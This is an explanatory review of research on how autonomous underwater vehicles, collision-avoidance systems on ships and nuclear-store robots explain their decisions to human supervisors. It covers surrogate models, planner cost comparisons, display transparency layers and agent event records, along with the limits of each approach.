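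One of the videos shows how a list of reasons can help. The operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, and by the time she asks again, a different reason has become the most likely. This change affected the ratings of the group given one reason more than those of the other two groups. People who had seen a list already knew about the new reason, but to the others the program seemed to have contradicted itself. The disadvantage of giving one reason may fade with practice, since by the last video the one-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

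With a list of possible causes, the operator also knows what to look for. If the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, it will go all the way to the surface, where it could encounter a boat. If it is moving to its safe depth, it will level off at five metres. She can then tell which is happening from the next few depth readings. If she has heard only about the GPS fix and the vehicle levels off at five metres, she will need another explanation.

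### Learning the tree from the vehicle

In 2022, Gavriilidis and colleagues proposed learning the decision tree from the vehicle's own data instead of an expert's commentary. The result is a surrogate model, a simple model that people can read, trained to make the same choices as a more complicated system.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) built a surrogate model for SeeByte's software in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. They recorded 5,056 moments from ten simulated missions, noting what the vehicle was doing at each moment, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle, and five facts about its situation, including its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. They trained a decision tree to predict the behaviour from those facts. It was right about 90 percent of the time, and a small neural network did no better. In a trial with two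 surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right 99 percent of the time.

The river trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation, so the second figure doesn't show that the tree works better on real vehicles. Both figures are also averages over whole missions. For much of a mission nothing changes, but operators are more likely to ask questions when the behaviour changes. In all its errors on the river, the tree confused surveying and travelling, and the researchers suspect that their data lacked a fact that would mark the switch between them.

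The 2023 system has three types of explanation. One gives the cause of the current behaviour, and another answers what-if questions. The third is for replanning, when something unexpected forces the vehicle to change its plan, such as an obstacle in its path or a risk to the vehicle that makes it stop somewhere new. This deserves a category of its own because the operator still has the old plan in mind. She needs to hear what has changed since she approved it, and a description of the new behaviour would not tell her. (Why a vehicle chose one detour over another is a separate question, which researchers have studied mainly in ships.)

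Replanning was also one of the tree's weak points. In some simulations, the vehicle met an obstacle, changed its plan and continued towards its objective, but the tree did not capture this.

A surrogate may predict the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. The researchers also calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each fact moved the model's prediction away from its starting estimate. In one case, the tree used three facts to reach its prediction, but the Shapley values attributed the prediction entirely to the current objective. An operator asking which fact mattered would get a different answer from each method, and neither answer would come from the software steering the vehicle. Some robots avoid this problem by recording their own reasons.

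The surrogate also lacks one of MIRIAM's strengths. It predicts and explains only one behaviour, so the operator no longer sees the other possibilities or how likely they are.

### Templates and language models

Templates take a long time to write and need extending whenever a vehicle gains a new behaviour. A language model could in principle describe any situation. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained three small models to turn a vehicle's status into explanations. Mistral-7B performed best, but it is far weaker than the models available now.

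Twenty-one people from the robotics industry and universities, most of them familiar with autonomous vehicles, saw explanations of three scenarios. They chose the explanation that best conveyed the robot's state, without knowing where each came from. They preferred a template written by experts 70 percent of the time and the language model's version 15 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they liked both or neither.

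This overstates the preference, because each scenario offered two templates and only one explanation from the model. People choosing at random would have picked a template twice as often as the model's explanation. They picked one almost five times as often, so some preference probably remains. The researchers had found that untrained models tended to pad their answers with material that operators have little use for.

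Accuracy is a bigger concern than style. The trained models scored about 98 percent for accuracy, but this score is based on whether an explanation mentions the right things, such as the vehicle's speed, heading and current behaviour. An explanation could get all of these right and still give the wrong reason. The models had learned their reasons from examples that another language model, GPT-3.5, wrote using the recorded status of simulated vehicles. Much like MIRIAM's expert, GPT-3.5 was an outside observer suggesting why the vehicle might have acted as it did.

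The same people also watched videos of missions and answered multiple-choice questions about them. They got 76 percent right with explanations of why the vehicle was acting as it was, 70 percent with answers to why-not questions, and 60 percent with answers to what-if questions. Guessing would have given 33 percent. The researchers conclude that the explanations helped, but nobody watched the videos without explanations, so people may have got some answers right from the videos alone.

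Participants given explanations of why the vehicle acted as it did correctly answered every question about its decisions, but only 47 percent of those about where things were. Explanations of why it did not act differently raised the second figure to 78 percent. An operator who wants to know whether the vehicle is near an obstacle may learn more by asking why it isn't taking another course. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* (Gavriilidis, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Heriot-Watt, brings this line of work together, from surrogate models to the comparison of templates with language models.

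Language models can also help find the cause. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a system called AURA on a small tethered vehicle in a water tank. AURA runs a simulation of the vehicle alongside the real one. When the two differ more than usual, one language model describes the problem in words. Another consults manuals and engineering forums, ranks the possible causes and shows the operator the most likely one with the evidence for it. The operator can add information, object or suggest another cause. Once the operator and the model agree on a diagnosis, AURA stores it for future use.

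Reaching a diagnosis took an average of 6.2 turns of conversation with no stored cases and 1.8 with five. A single expert scored how specific AURA's first description of the problem was, and the average score rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

Neither measure counts how often the agreed diagnosis was wrong, and a faster diagnosis is only an improvement if it is correct. The new problems belonged to the same general classes as the stored ones, which suited a system that looks for similar cases. If a new fault looked like an old one, AURA would suggest the familiar cause, and the operator would have little opportunity to notice the mistake in a two-turn conversation. Showing her the second-ranked cause as well would add one line to the conversation.

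### Does a list of causes overload the operator?

An operator may be watching several vehicles at once, and every extra reason takes time to read. Winikoff found that a full explanation was sometimes worse than none. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) tested an early version of MIRIAM on 16 SeeByte employees. This version reported status and faults but did not yet explain behaviour. Two of the employees thought it sometimes gave too much information, although one suspected this was because the researchers had run the mission at eight times normal speed.

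Overall, though, the chat seems to have helped them. The researchers paused the mission to ask eight questions about it, and participants who relied more on the chat answered more correctly. This is only a correlation, and nobody did the task without the chat. But the participants turned to the chat more often than to the chart display, even though they had helped to develop the display.

In the 2018 experiment on styles of answer, the group given brief lists rated its explanations most worth reading (6.2 out of 7, against 5.6 for the group given a single detailed reason). The difference was not significant, but there is no sign that a brief list was a burden. However, the participants were watching videos and had nothing else to do, and the researchers left the effect on mental workload to future studies. A brief list could therefore still burden an operator in the middle of a difficult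 mission.

When an explanation has to be shortened, it seems safer to cut the account of what the vehicle did and the background detail before cutting the cause. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed 238 members of the public videos of an inspection robot failing to complete its missions, and asked them to identify the fault before and after reading an explanation. Participants became better at identifying the fault when the explanation included the circumstances, such as a low battery. An explanation that only recounted what the robot had done, such as setting off and then slowing to a stop, made them more confident but no more accurate. Trained operators might not be misled so easily.

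A brief list therefore seems a sensible default when more than one cause fits, even though the measured benefit is small and uncertain. The list adds only a few words, and MIRIAM drops reasons from it when the data rule them out.

Giving only one reason can also hide a dangerous fault, though the experiment did not test this. MIRIAM's single reason was the one with the highest confidence. Vehicles surface for routine reasons far more often than because of a fault, so a program that always gives the most likely reason will report a GPS fix almost every time, even when the vehicle is leaking. A list that ranked reasons by danger as well as probability might be better. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues describe a system that already reports a fault in an underwater vehicle with its type and a risk level of high, standard or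 low. With such a risk level, a possible leak could go at the top of the list even at low confidence, and the operator could check for water before assuming that the vehicle had surfaced only for a GPS fix.

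## Ships: why this avoidance route?

MIRIAM and the surrogate models explain an underwater vehicle's behaviour from outside the software that steers it. On a ship with automatic collision avoidance, the explanation can come directly from the collision-avoidance software. Before each manoeuvre, this software scores dozens of possible routes and picks the one that scores best. If an officer asks why the ship is turning to starboard (right) instead of port (left), the software can report the difference between the two routes' scores.

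Researchers, mostly in Norway, have tested such explanations and related displays with ships' officers and nautical students. The participants knew the work, but the ships they supervised were simulated.

### The rules and the closest point of approach

Ships avoid each other under the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972). When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. It must keep out of the way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed, but may act once it is clear that the give-way vessel is not keeping out of the way.

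A ship must also make its intentions visible. The regulations call for early changes of course or speed, large enough for another ship to notice by eye or on radar, and discourage a series of small ones. A detour that looks wasteful on a supervisor's chart may be correct, because other ships might not notice a smaller one.

The regulations leave a lot to judgement. They require ships to pass at a "safe distance" without giving a figure, and they provide for cases where a ship may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A programmer has to choose numbers in advance for decisions that an officer can make case by case.

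Navigators already use the closest point of approach, the smallest distance two ships will reach if both follow their expected tracks. A ferry two miles away may be harmless if it will pass a mile behind. But a tanker five miles away is a danger if its compass bearing stays the same as it approaches, because the two ships are then usually heading for the same place at the same time.

### How a planner picks a route

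Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016), in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, describe a planner that later researchers have used widely. It works alongside an autopilot that follows a planned route:

1. The planner lists its options. There are 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and four engine settings (normal, slow, stop and full reverse). Together they make 52 candidates, one of which is to carry on as planned.
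2. It simulates where each candidate would take the ship, allowing for wind, current and how quickly the ship can turn or slow down. In the basic version, it predicts that every other vessel will continue in a straight line at its present speed.
3. It gives each candidate a cost.
4. It sends the candidate with the lowest cost to the autopilot. Five seconds later it starts again with new sensor data.

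The cost of a possible collision depends on a risk factor. With the typical settings, this is

risk factor = (1 / time until the encounter) × (safety distance / predicted distance)⁴

if the other vessel comes within the safety distance, and zero if it does not. Halving the predicted distance makes the risk factor 16 times as large, while halving the time only doubles it. The planner multiplies the result by a figure that grows with the square of the two vessels' relative speed, because a fast collision does more damage.

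It then adds penalties for breaking the head-on or crossing rule, running aground, leaving the planned course or speed, and switching away from the manoeuvre it chose last time. It generally penalises a turn to port more than an equal turn to starboard, in keeping with the regulations.

Engineers set the size of each penalty, and their settings can decide the route. In one simulated encounter, another ship was approaching head-on, but it was so far away that the planner did not yet apply the head-on rule. The ship turned to port, which kept it closer to its planned route and away from the shore. An officer would probably have expected a turn to starboard. Johansen and colleagues note that different settings would have made the ship slow down or stop instead.

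### From costs to an explanation

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this planner to produce contrastive explanations. A route's total cost is the sum of seven components, which cover collision risk, compliance with the regulations, transitions between manoeuvres, departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and changes from the ship's previous speed and course.

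The fact is the route the planner chose, and the foil is the route the officer might have expected. The software first finds every component on which the fact has a lower cost than the foil. Because the fact has the lowest total cost, there must be at least one such component unless the two routes have the same cost on every component. The software then builds the explanation around the component with the largest difference.

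Here is an example with three components and invented figures, in which the planner has chosen a turn to starboard:

| Route | Collision risk | Rule compliance | Course deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starboard turn (chosen) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Original route | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Port turn | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 |

Compared with the original route, the starboard turn lowers the penalty for collision risk by 16 and the penalty for breaking rules by 5, but raises the penalty for course deviation by 3. The explanation therefore cites collision risk. Compared with the port turn, the starboard turn lowers the penalty for collision risk by only 1 but the penalty for breaking rules by 9, so the explanation cites rule compliance.

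A saving of 16 isn't useful to an officer, so the software translates each cost into terms she knows. It expresses collision risk as the distance at the closest point of approach, and rule compliance as the number of the relevant rule. In this example, she might read that the original route would pass 100 metres from the ferry and the new one 500 metres, and that a turn to port would break Rule 14.

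The explanation leaves out course deviation, the only component on which the chosen route is worse than both alternatives. This keeps the explanation short, and a small detour hardly matters when the alternative is a near miss. But an officer who reads only about the chosen route's advantages may find it harder to question that route. When the totals are close, the explanation would be fairer if it also mentioned the main drawback.

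The choice of foil matters as much as the choice of component. The software always compares the chosen route with the original one. It also compares it with the lowest-cost alternative of a particular kind, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a route closer to the original. Using the lowest-cost alternative is a good rule, because a comparison with an absurdly sharp port turn would make the chosen route look better than it is.

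One weakness of the method is that the engineers' settings can change the reason it gives without changing the route. Suppose the engineers multiply the rule compliance costs by four. These costs become 0, 20 and 36, and the totals become 7, 40 and 43. The starboard turn still has the lowest total, but its largest saving over the original route is now 20 for rule compliance, ahead of 16 for collision risk. The officer therefore gets a different reason for the same turn in the same traffic. Both reasons are true, but she might wrongly conclude that the second situation was less dangerous.

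Translating costs into distances can also cause confusion. One route might pass a ferry at 300 metres in ten minutes' time and another at 310 metres in five minutes' time, with both distances inside the safety distance and the same relative speed. Under the 2016 formula, the first route has only a little over half the collision risk of the second, because the encounter happens later. If this were the largest reduction in cost, the officer would read that the ship had chosen the first route for its closest point of approach, even though that route passes ten metres closer to the ferry.

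### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues tried the method on four experienced mariners, who all held or had held a senior deck officer's certificate. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather and decided whether to accept the planner's manoeuvre.

The software predicted the traffic in five-second steps until it reached the point where the planner would first leave the original route, so it could show the explanations before the manoeuvre began. The screen showed a map of the chosen route, the original route and one alternative, a table of their courses and speeds, the two explanations, and a list of nearby vessels. The officers could pause and rewind the video.

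| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| First encounter with one vessel | 4 | 0 |
| Second encounter with one vessel | 4 | 0 |
| Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two vessels crossing, one with right of way | 3 | 1 |

In the encounter with two head-on vessels, three of the four officers declined the planner's route because they wanted to contact the other ships and then take an alternative route that broke one of the collision rules. They had the planner's reasons but still disagreed, since the planner had no way to communicate with anyone. The fourth officer accepted the route and found the comparison with the alternative helpful in deciding.

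The study had no agreed correct answers and no group without explanations, so it can't show who was right or whether the explanations led to better decisions. The evidence that the explanations helped comes from a questionnaire. The officers generally rated them as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the screen gave them enough information to decide. The screen lacked the radar plotting tools and camera pictures that a navigator would normally have.

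Jose and colleagues also report that explanations increased workload, but they inferred this from officers' answers about how explanations affected their ability to react quickly. The questionnaire had no direct question about workload. One officer had paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations would be useful with several ships around, and could even shorten reaction times.

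From these comments, Jose and colleagues conclude that a system need not explain every manoeuvre and could give explanations on demand. This is reasonable, but the evidence is slight. They link the extra workload to simple encounters, but the officers answered the workload question only once, after all four encounters. The officer who ignored the explanations may also not have found them much of a burden.

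An on-demand system also relies on officers to notice that they need an explanation, and an officer who wrongly believes she understands a manoeuvre will not ask about it.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the foil, or alternative, themselves, and one suggested that the software could propose one first and let the supervisor change it. Another saw little point in slower alternatives, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. When time is short, a default foil that the officer can change seems better than choosing one from scratch.

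One officer expected the explanations to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly, so a poor choice is harder to undo. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat with a top speed of about 34 knots. An officer on a container ship would have to decide much earlier, when traffic predictions are less reliable.

### Seven students who saw only the route

An earlier Norwegian experiment shows how supervisors manage without being told the reasons for a route. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The students were asked to imagine overseeing eight ships from a control centre. When a ship needed attention, they entered a full-size bridge simulator and found a proposed route drawn on the electronic chart, with no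 explanation. They had at least a minute before the ship had to manoeuvre.

Each student faced eight situations taken from real traffic in a fjord, for 56 runs in all. The AI was a mock-up, and an experienced navigator had drawn its routes. Four of the eight routes were deliberately poor, although none would have led to a collision.

The students supervised well in simple traffic and less well in complicated traffic. In one situation all seven intervened, as the researchers' experts thought they should. In another, five intervened when the experts saw no need to. Two of these five brought their ship dangerously close to another vessel and, when interviewed afterwards, were unaware that they had.

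The students also differed greatly. One took over in seven of the eight situations, rejecting all four poor routes and three of the four good ones, while another took over in only two.

Several students made unnecessary interventions only because they wanted to start the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting for the system. An explanation would not have prevented this, but a button to approve the route and carry it out immediately would have.

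On average, the students rated the ease of understanding the system's suggestions at 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings showed no clear relationship to how well the students judged when to intervene, although with seven people only a very strong relationship would have been visible. This result is still a reason for caution about the officers' questionnaire, which also measured how well people felt they understood.

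Most of the students found the suggestions much harder to follow when more than one other ship was involved. Almost all mentioned the same situation, with two ships approaching from starboard. The proposed route appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both, but it would actually have taken the ship behind the first vessel and then to port, to leave more room for the second. A student who misread the route this way might have seen no reason to ask for an explanation, so a system that explains only on request could have left the mistake uncorrected. One line saying that the ship would pass behind the first vessel would probably have prevented the mistake.

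Madsen and colleagues then asked what would make the system clearer. All seven students wanted to fast-forward to see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to know which collision rule the system was applying, three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of preference. Only the last request comes close to asking why the system chose one route rather than another. The students mainly wanted to know what would happen next, which a good display can show without giving reasons.

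### What to show before anyone asks

If some information should always be visible, designers have to decide what comes first. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, divide it into three layers, each of which adds to the one before. They illustrate the layers with a radar screen on which another ship is approaching head-on:

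| Layer | What it adds to the screen |
|---|---|
| Decision | The ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, its coming 12-degree turn to starboard, and a label showing that it intends to give way |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, and the directions in which the ship is free to manoeuvre |
| Input data | Every vessel that the system has detected, with its type, and the condition of the sensors |

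The software works from sensor data to analysis to decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain these in reverse order because they expect a supervisor to want to know first whether the system can avoid the collision at all. If the answer satisfies her, she does not need to look further.

Navigators had a large part in designing the displays. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information their work requires, and developed the displays in workshops with five.

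*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test, in which another 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, half of them complex, using displays with four levels of detail. More detail improved their situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. It also made up for the effect of complex traffic on their comprehension of what the system was doing. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, which may be a problem for an officer who has one minute rather than ten.

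This evidence is stronger than that from the study with four officers, because it comes from more people and compares different amounts of information. It also suggests that reading reasons may take longer without feeling more strenuous. But the navigators only had to interpret what the system was doing. Deciding whether to overrule it is harder, and someone can understand a plan without noticing that it is a bad one.

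*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), a later simulator study, gives some reason to worry about this. It tested a similar set of layers with nautical students and licensed navigators. The participants preferred layers that helped them foresee what would happen next, much as the seven students had. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Seeing the ship's plan clearly may encourage a supervisor to go along with it.

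None of these layers shows an officer why the ship is not turning to port. The analysis layer does show which vessel the planner ranks as most dangerous, and when only one other vessel is involved, she can often work out the reason from that. With several vessels, comparing routes adds information that the layers lack. A sensible display might always show the decision layer, automatically add a comparison with one alternative route when more than one vessel affects the route, and let the officer choose any further alternatives to compare.

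After reviewing 100 studies, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that the system estimate the operator's state, including her workload, and adapt what it displays as an explanation and when. They also find that operators' unsafe actions cluster around handovers and emergencies, when people have little time to read. Showing less at such moments could help. But a workload estimate cannot identify which vessel an officer has overlooked, so the system could easily hide the information she needs about it.

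### What the planner's costs cannot show

An explanation taken from the planner's costs has an important advantage over MIRIAM's tree because it is based on the numbers the planner actually used to choose the route. Any flaws in those numbers also carry over into the explanation.

Differences in cost between routes don't measure probability. In the invented example, the original route has a cost of 25 and the starboard turn a cost of 7, but that doesn't mean a collision is three to four times as likely on the original route. Part of the difference comes from penalties for breaking rules and leaving the course, and even the collision component is a formula that engineers have adjusted until the ship behaves well. Likewise, the gap of 9 between the starboard and port turns doesn't measure the software's confidence that starboard is better.

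An officer who asks "how sure were you?" would learn more if the planner tested its choice against small errors in its predictions. Johansen and colleagues did this by adding predictions in which the other vessels moved one metre per second faster or slower, or three degrees to either side. In one crowded crossing, the basic planner found a safe but fragile route through the traffic. With the extra predictions, the ship stopped and waited for the others to pass. It would help an officer to be warned that the proposed route is safe only if a ferry keeps its present speed, because she can watch for changes.

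The costs also cannot reveal an objective that nobody programmed. The three officers who wanted to contact the other ships were considering an agreement with them, but the planner had no component for this. It could compare the two routes on risk and rules, but it could not give agreement with the other ships as a reason for its choice.

Missing rules are harder to spot than missing objectives, because the explanation may seem to cover them. The 2016 planner included the main collision rules but left out special cases such as narrow channels and traffic separation schemes (marked lanes for ships travelling in opposite directions). In a narrow channel, a ship must keep as close to the starboard edge as is safe. A planner without this rule could propose a route down the middle and give it a rule compliance cost of zero. The officer would then read that the route complied with the rules, although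 the planner had checked only the rules programmed into it.

The planner's list of candidates also limits which questions the software can answer. Each of the 52 candidates keeps the same change of course and the same engine setting throughout the prediction. An officer might ask why the ship does not slow down now and turn in three minutes. The software has not evaluated that route, so it would have to simulate it first. Allowing one change of plan during the prediction raises the number of combinations to 2,704. This takes more computing but would let the software answer many more of the questions that officers ask.

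In encounters with several ships, the 2016 planner bases its collision cost on the most dangerous moment with any one vessel, rather than adding up the danger from all of them. If a later version does the same, an explanation may mention one ship when the officer is worried about two. For example, she could read that the new route passes well clear of a tanker but learn nothing about the ferry behind it, which is why she asked.

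The most dangerous gap concerns what the system perceives. In the tests by Jose and colleagues, the planner knew exactly where the other vessels were, and those vessels did not manoeuvre. A real ship has to work out positions from radar, cameras and radio signals, and may get them wrong. If it places a ferry 300 metres from its true position, the explanation will give a precise but wrong closest point of approach. If it misses a kayak altogether, the planner will ignore the kayak when comparing routes and may choose a course straight through it. The explanation would then describe the planner's calculation accurately without mentioning the kayak.

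Comparing the chosen route with more alternatives would not help, because the planner would judge them all using the same faulty picture. The officer needs the input data layer, or at least a list of detected vessels like the one Jose and colleagues displayed, to check against the radar and the view from the bridge. If a vessel is missing from the list, she should take over or correct the picture before giving any weight to the planner's reasons.

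## Nuclear robots: asking workers what they would need to know

The operator of a robot in a nuclear waste store usually can't look at the store directly, because the robot is there to keep people away from the radiation. A ship's officer who doubts the list of detected vessels can look out of the window, but the operator learns most of what she knows about the store through the robot. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will record and show her.

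A research report from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns that machine learning often makes a system's decisions hard to follow step by step, which leaves its malfunctions "mysterious". ONR staff helped Luckcuck and colleagues write principles under which autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". One way to find out what this requires in practice is to ask the people who will work with the machines.

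### Sixteen people and their scenarios

A system's explainability requirements set out what it must be able to explain and how. In 2022, Hazel Taylor and four colleagues published an interview study on these requirements, *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* They presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders in safety-critical nuclear work, asked what information those people would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things. Luckcuck and colleagues, including Taylor, describe the study as a beginning and planned to base further work on it.

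These 16 people knew the industry, unlike most participants in the experiments with household robots and cars. But "stakeholder" can include regulators and engineers as well as operators, and all 16 were responding to scenarios rather than supervising a robot.

People explain a deliberate act by what the person believed and wanted ("she took the long way round because she thought the corridor was closed"), but they explain an accident by what caused it ("she fell because the floor was wet"). In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that participants expected from robots referred to perception, thinking or desire, and very few referred to feelings or choice. The study was about robots' appearance, not nuclear work, but it suggests that an agent with explicit beliefs and goals can offer roughly the kind of explanation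 people expect. If a rover has stopped because a wheel has jammed, though, the worker needs an explanation of the cause instead.

When Taylor and colleagues did their interviews, there was little evidence about which explanations users prefer. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the robot's goal. In the larger study, these explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may be why people liked them. In the smaller one, some actions were better explained by the conditions that made them possible. Both studies asked users for their views only after the researchers had built the system.

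### From a sensor reading to a changed plan

The imaginary rover that went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B takes a radiation reading at each stop to check that the steel drums of waste are intact. It must keep a set distance from the drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can.

In the design by Luckcuck and colleagues, all information in the system goes to the belief-desire-intention agent and to the Explainer, the program that answers questions about the agent's decisions. Other components may communicate directly only if they send the same information to both at the same time, because the Explainer can't account for events it has no record of.

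When the rover's sensors pick up something on the way to B, other software processes the raw signal, and the agent then forms a belief that there is an obstacle. The belief triggers a plan that programmers wrote before the mission, and the rover heads for C. The Explainer stores the sensor data, the belief and the plan. If the operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B, the Explainer can give the obstacle and the rule against collisions as reasons, and attach a picture of the supposed obstacle.

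### Reading the agent's record backwards

Luckcuck and colleagues had not built their design, but a prototype of its central part already existed. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) added a record of events to agents written in Gwendolen, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents. A Gwendolen plan consists of an event that triggers it, a condition that the agent's beliefs and goals must satisfy, and a list of steps. For the rover, the event could be a new belief that the path is blocked, the condition could be that another waypoint remains unvisited, and the only step could be to go to that waypoint.

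The software adds an entry to the record when the agent gains or loses a belief, finds the plans that apply, chooses one, or acts. It answers a question by working backwards through these entries. With invented entries for the rover, the process would look like this:

| Question | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Why did you go to C? | The agent had chosen a plan that included the step "go to C" |
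| Why did you choose that plan? | The agent believed that the path to B was blocked and that C was unvisited |
| Why did you believe the path was blocked? | The belief came from the sensors |

A dictionary written for each application turns the program's logical statements into ordinary sentences, and the software leaves out steps that would not interest the user.

The record has to cover the past because a Gwendolen agent drops a belief about its surroundings when its sensors no longer support it. Once the rover has turned towards C, the obstacle may be out of view and so no longer among the agent's beliefs. A program that checked only current beliefs would find no reason for the detour. Saving the agent's full state at every step would slow it down, so Koeman and colleagues save the key events and reconstruct the state from them.

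The agent may also be doing several things at once, such as avoiding an obstacle while reporting a high radiation reading. Its record then mixes entries from both tasks. Koeman and colleagues give each task a number so that an explanation of the detour doesn't include a step from the radiation report.

Sometimes the true reason is disappointing. If several plans apply, a Gwendolen agent by default takes the one that comes first in the program. Suppose Waypoints C and D were both unvisited and within reach, and each had its own plan. The rover went to C because a programmer happened to write that plan first. An answer that mentioned only the obstacle and the unvisited waypoint would be accurate, but it could leave the operator thinking that something was wrong with D. Contrastive explanation helps here. If the software removes every reason that applies equally to C and D, as Winikoff does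 with his coffee-seeking agent, only the order of the plans is left. (A ship's planner would at least have costs to compare.)

### Was there really an obstacle?

The record shows that the agent believed there was an obstacle, but not whether there was one. Koeman and colleagues define beliefs as information that may be incomplete or incorrect. The agent would have taken the same detour whether it had detected a fallen drum or mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the same explanation would describe its reasoning correctly in both cases.

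Mathematical proof does not remove this problem. Engineers can check a Gwendolen program with a model checker, software that examines every way the program could behave to prove that it always has a certain property. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. Even if engineers prove this, the rover could be in the wrong corner of the store when it believes it has arrived. *In Terms of Explainability* similarly argues that engineers can build a provably correct model of a self-explaining system, but that a model of its surroundings has to simplify them and so cannot be completely correct.

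There is a similar gap between the agent's commands and what the rover does. The record shows that the agent carried out the step "go to C", but if a wheel slips on a wet floor, the only sign may be a later sensor reading that doesn't fit.

The picture is useful because it lets the operator decide for herself whether the dark shape is a drum or a shadow, without relying on the software that labelled it. But the picture still comes from the rover's camera. If the lens is dirty, she may see the same "obstacle" that the software did, and would need another sensor or a view from a different angle. If a laser scanner detected the object, a camera image might not show it at all. So the Explainer should show her the data that produced the belief and name the sensor it came from.

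Providing evidence is harder when the software missed an obstacle. Suppose the rover drives into a fallen drum lid and the operator asks why it didn't stop. The agent never had a belief about the lid, so the record contains no event for an explanation to start from. The Explainer could still show her the stored camera images from just before the collision.

Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, describes an imaginary case in which a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian and an investigator asks why it did not stop. The system replies that another car was close behind and that it could not perform any other manoeuvre. The investigator asks further questions about the second part of this answer and eventually learns that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because the packages they were carrying partly hid them. The car had therefore given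 priority to avoiding the vehicles around it. Its first answer reported this reasoning but did not mention the recognition error behind it.

To allow such questioning, Winikoff would give each component its own recorder and its own explainer. The user could ask about any part of an answer through a single interface. If a decision depended on a fact from the image software, the answer would include a link to that software, and the interface would send the next question there. The explainer could also rerun the image software on the stored image and on altered versions of it. If the rover's obstacle disappeared when the explainer brightened the shadow, the operator would have good reason to doubt that the obstacle was real. In other work on the same problem, *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) aims to explain what a robot believes as well as what it decides, allowing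 for noise and uncertainty.

Winikoff's proposal leaves open which explainer the interface should query when several components contribute to one decision. This is especially hard to settle when someone asks why the system did *not* do something, since no component took that action. To answer such a question, either the recorders must store the alternatives, or the explainers must be able to work out afterwards how the system could have chosen them.

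### Asking about something the rover has not done

The record is also not enough to answer an inspector who asks "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" before the rover has tried. The agent has to run through the instruction without moving the rover, and existing agents would probably need to be modified to do this. In the example, the agent answers that the rover's map shows X closer to a drum than the rules allow.

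This reply also depends on a belief, in this case about where the drum is. If somebody has moved the drum since the map was made, the rover could correctly refuse to go to X and then drive too close to the drum in its new position. An inspector testing the distance rule needs to check the map as well.

A refusal also applies only to the situation in which she asks. The rover must avoid high-radiation areas *if it can*, so it might refuse to enter one while another route is open but go in when that route is blocked. She would need to repeat the question with the other routes closed. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest testing each safety property in simulation before connecting the agent to a real robot, and a simulation would make it easy to vary the situation. Model checking can cover far more situations than an inspector has time to ask about, but questioning the agent lets her use her own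 plain words and get a reason.

### Can people say in advance what they will need?

Luckcuck and colleagues want designers to consult representative samples of everyone who will depend on a system's explanations. This matters because in their design the requirements determine what information the Explainer needs to store, so information that nobody asks for may be missing when an operator needs it.

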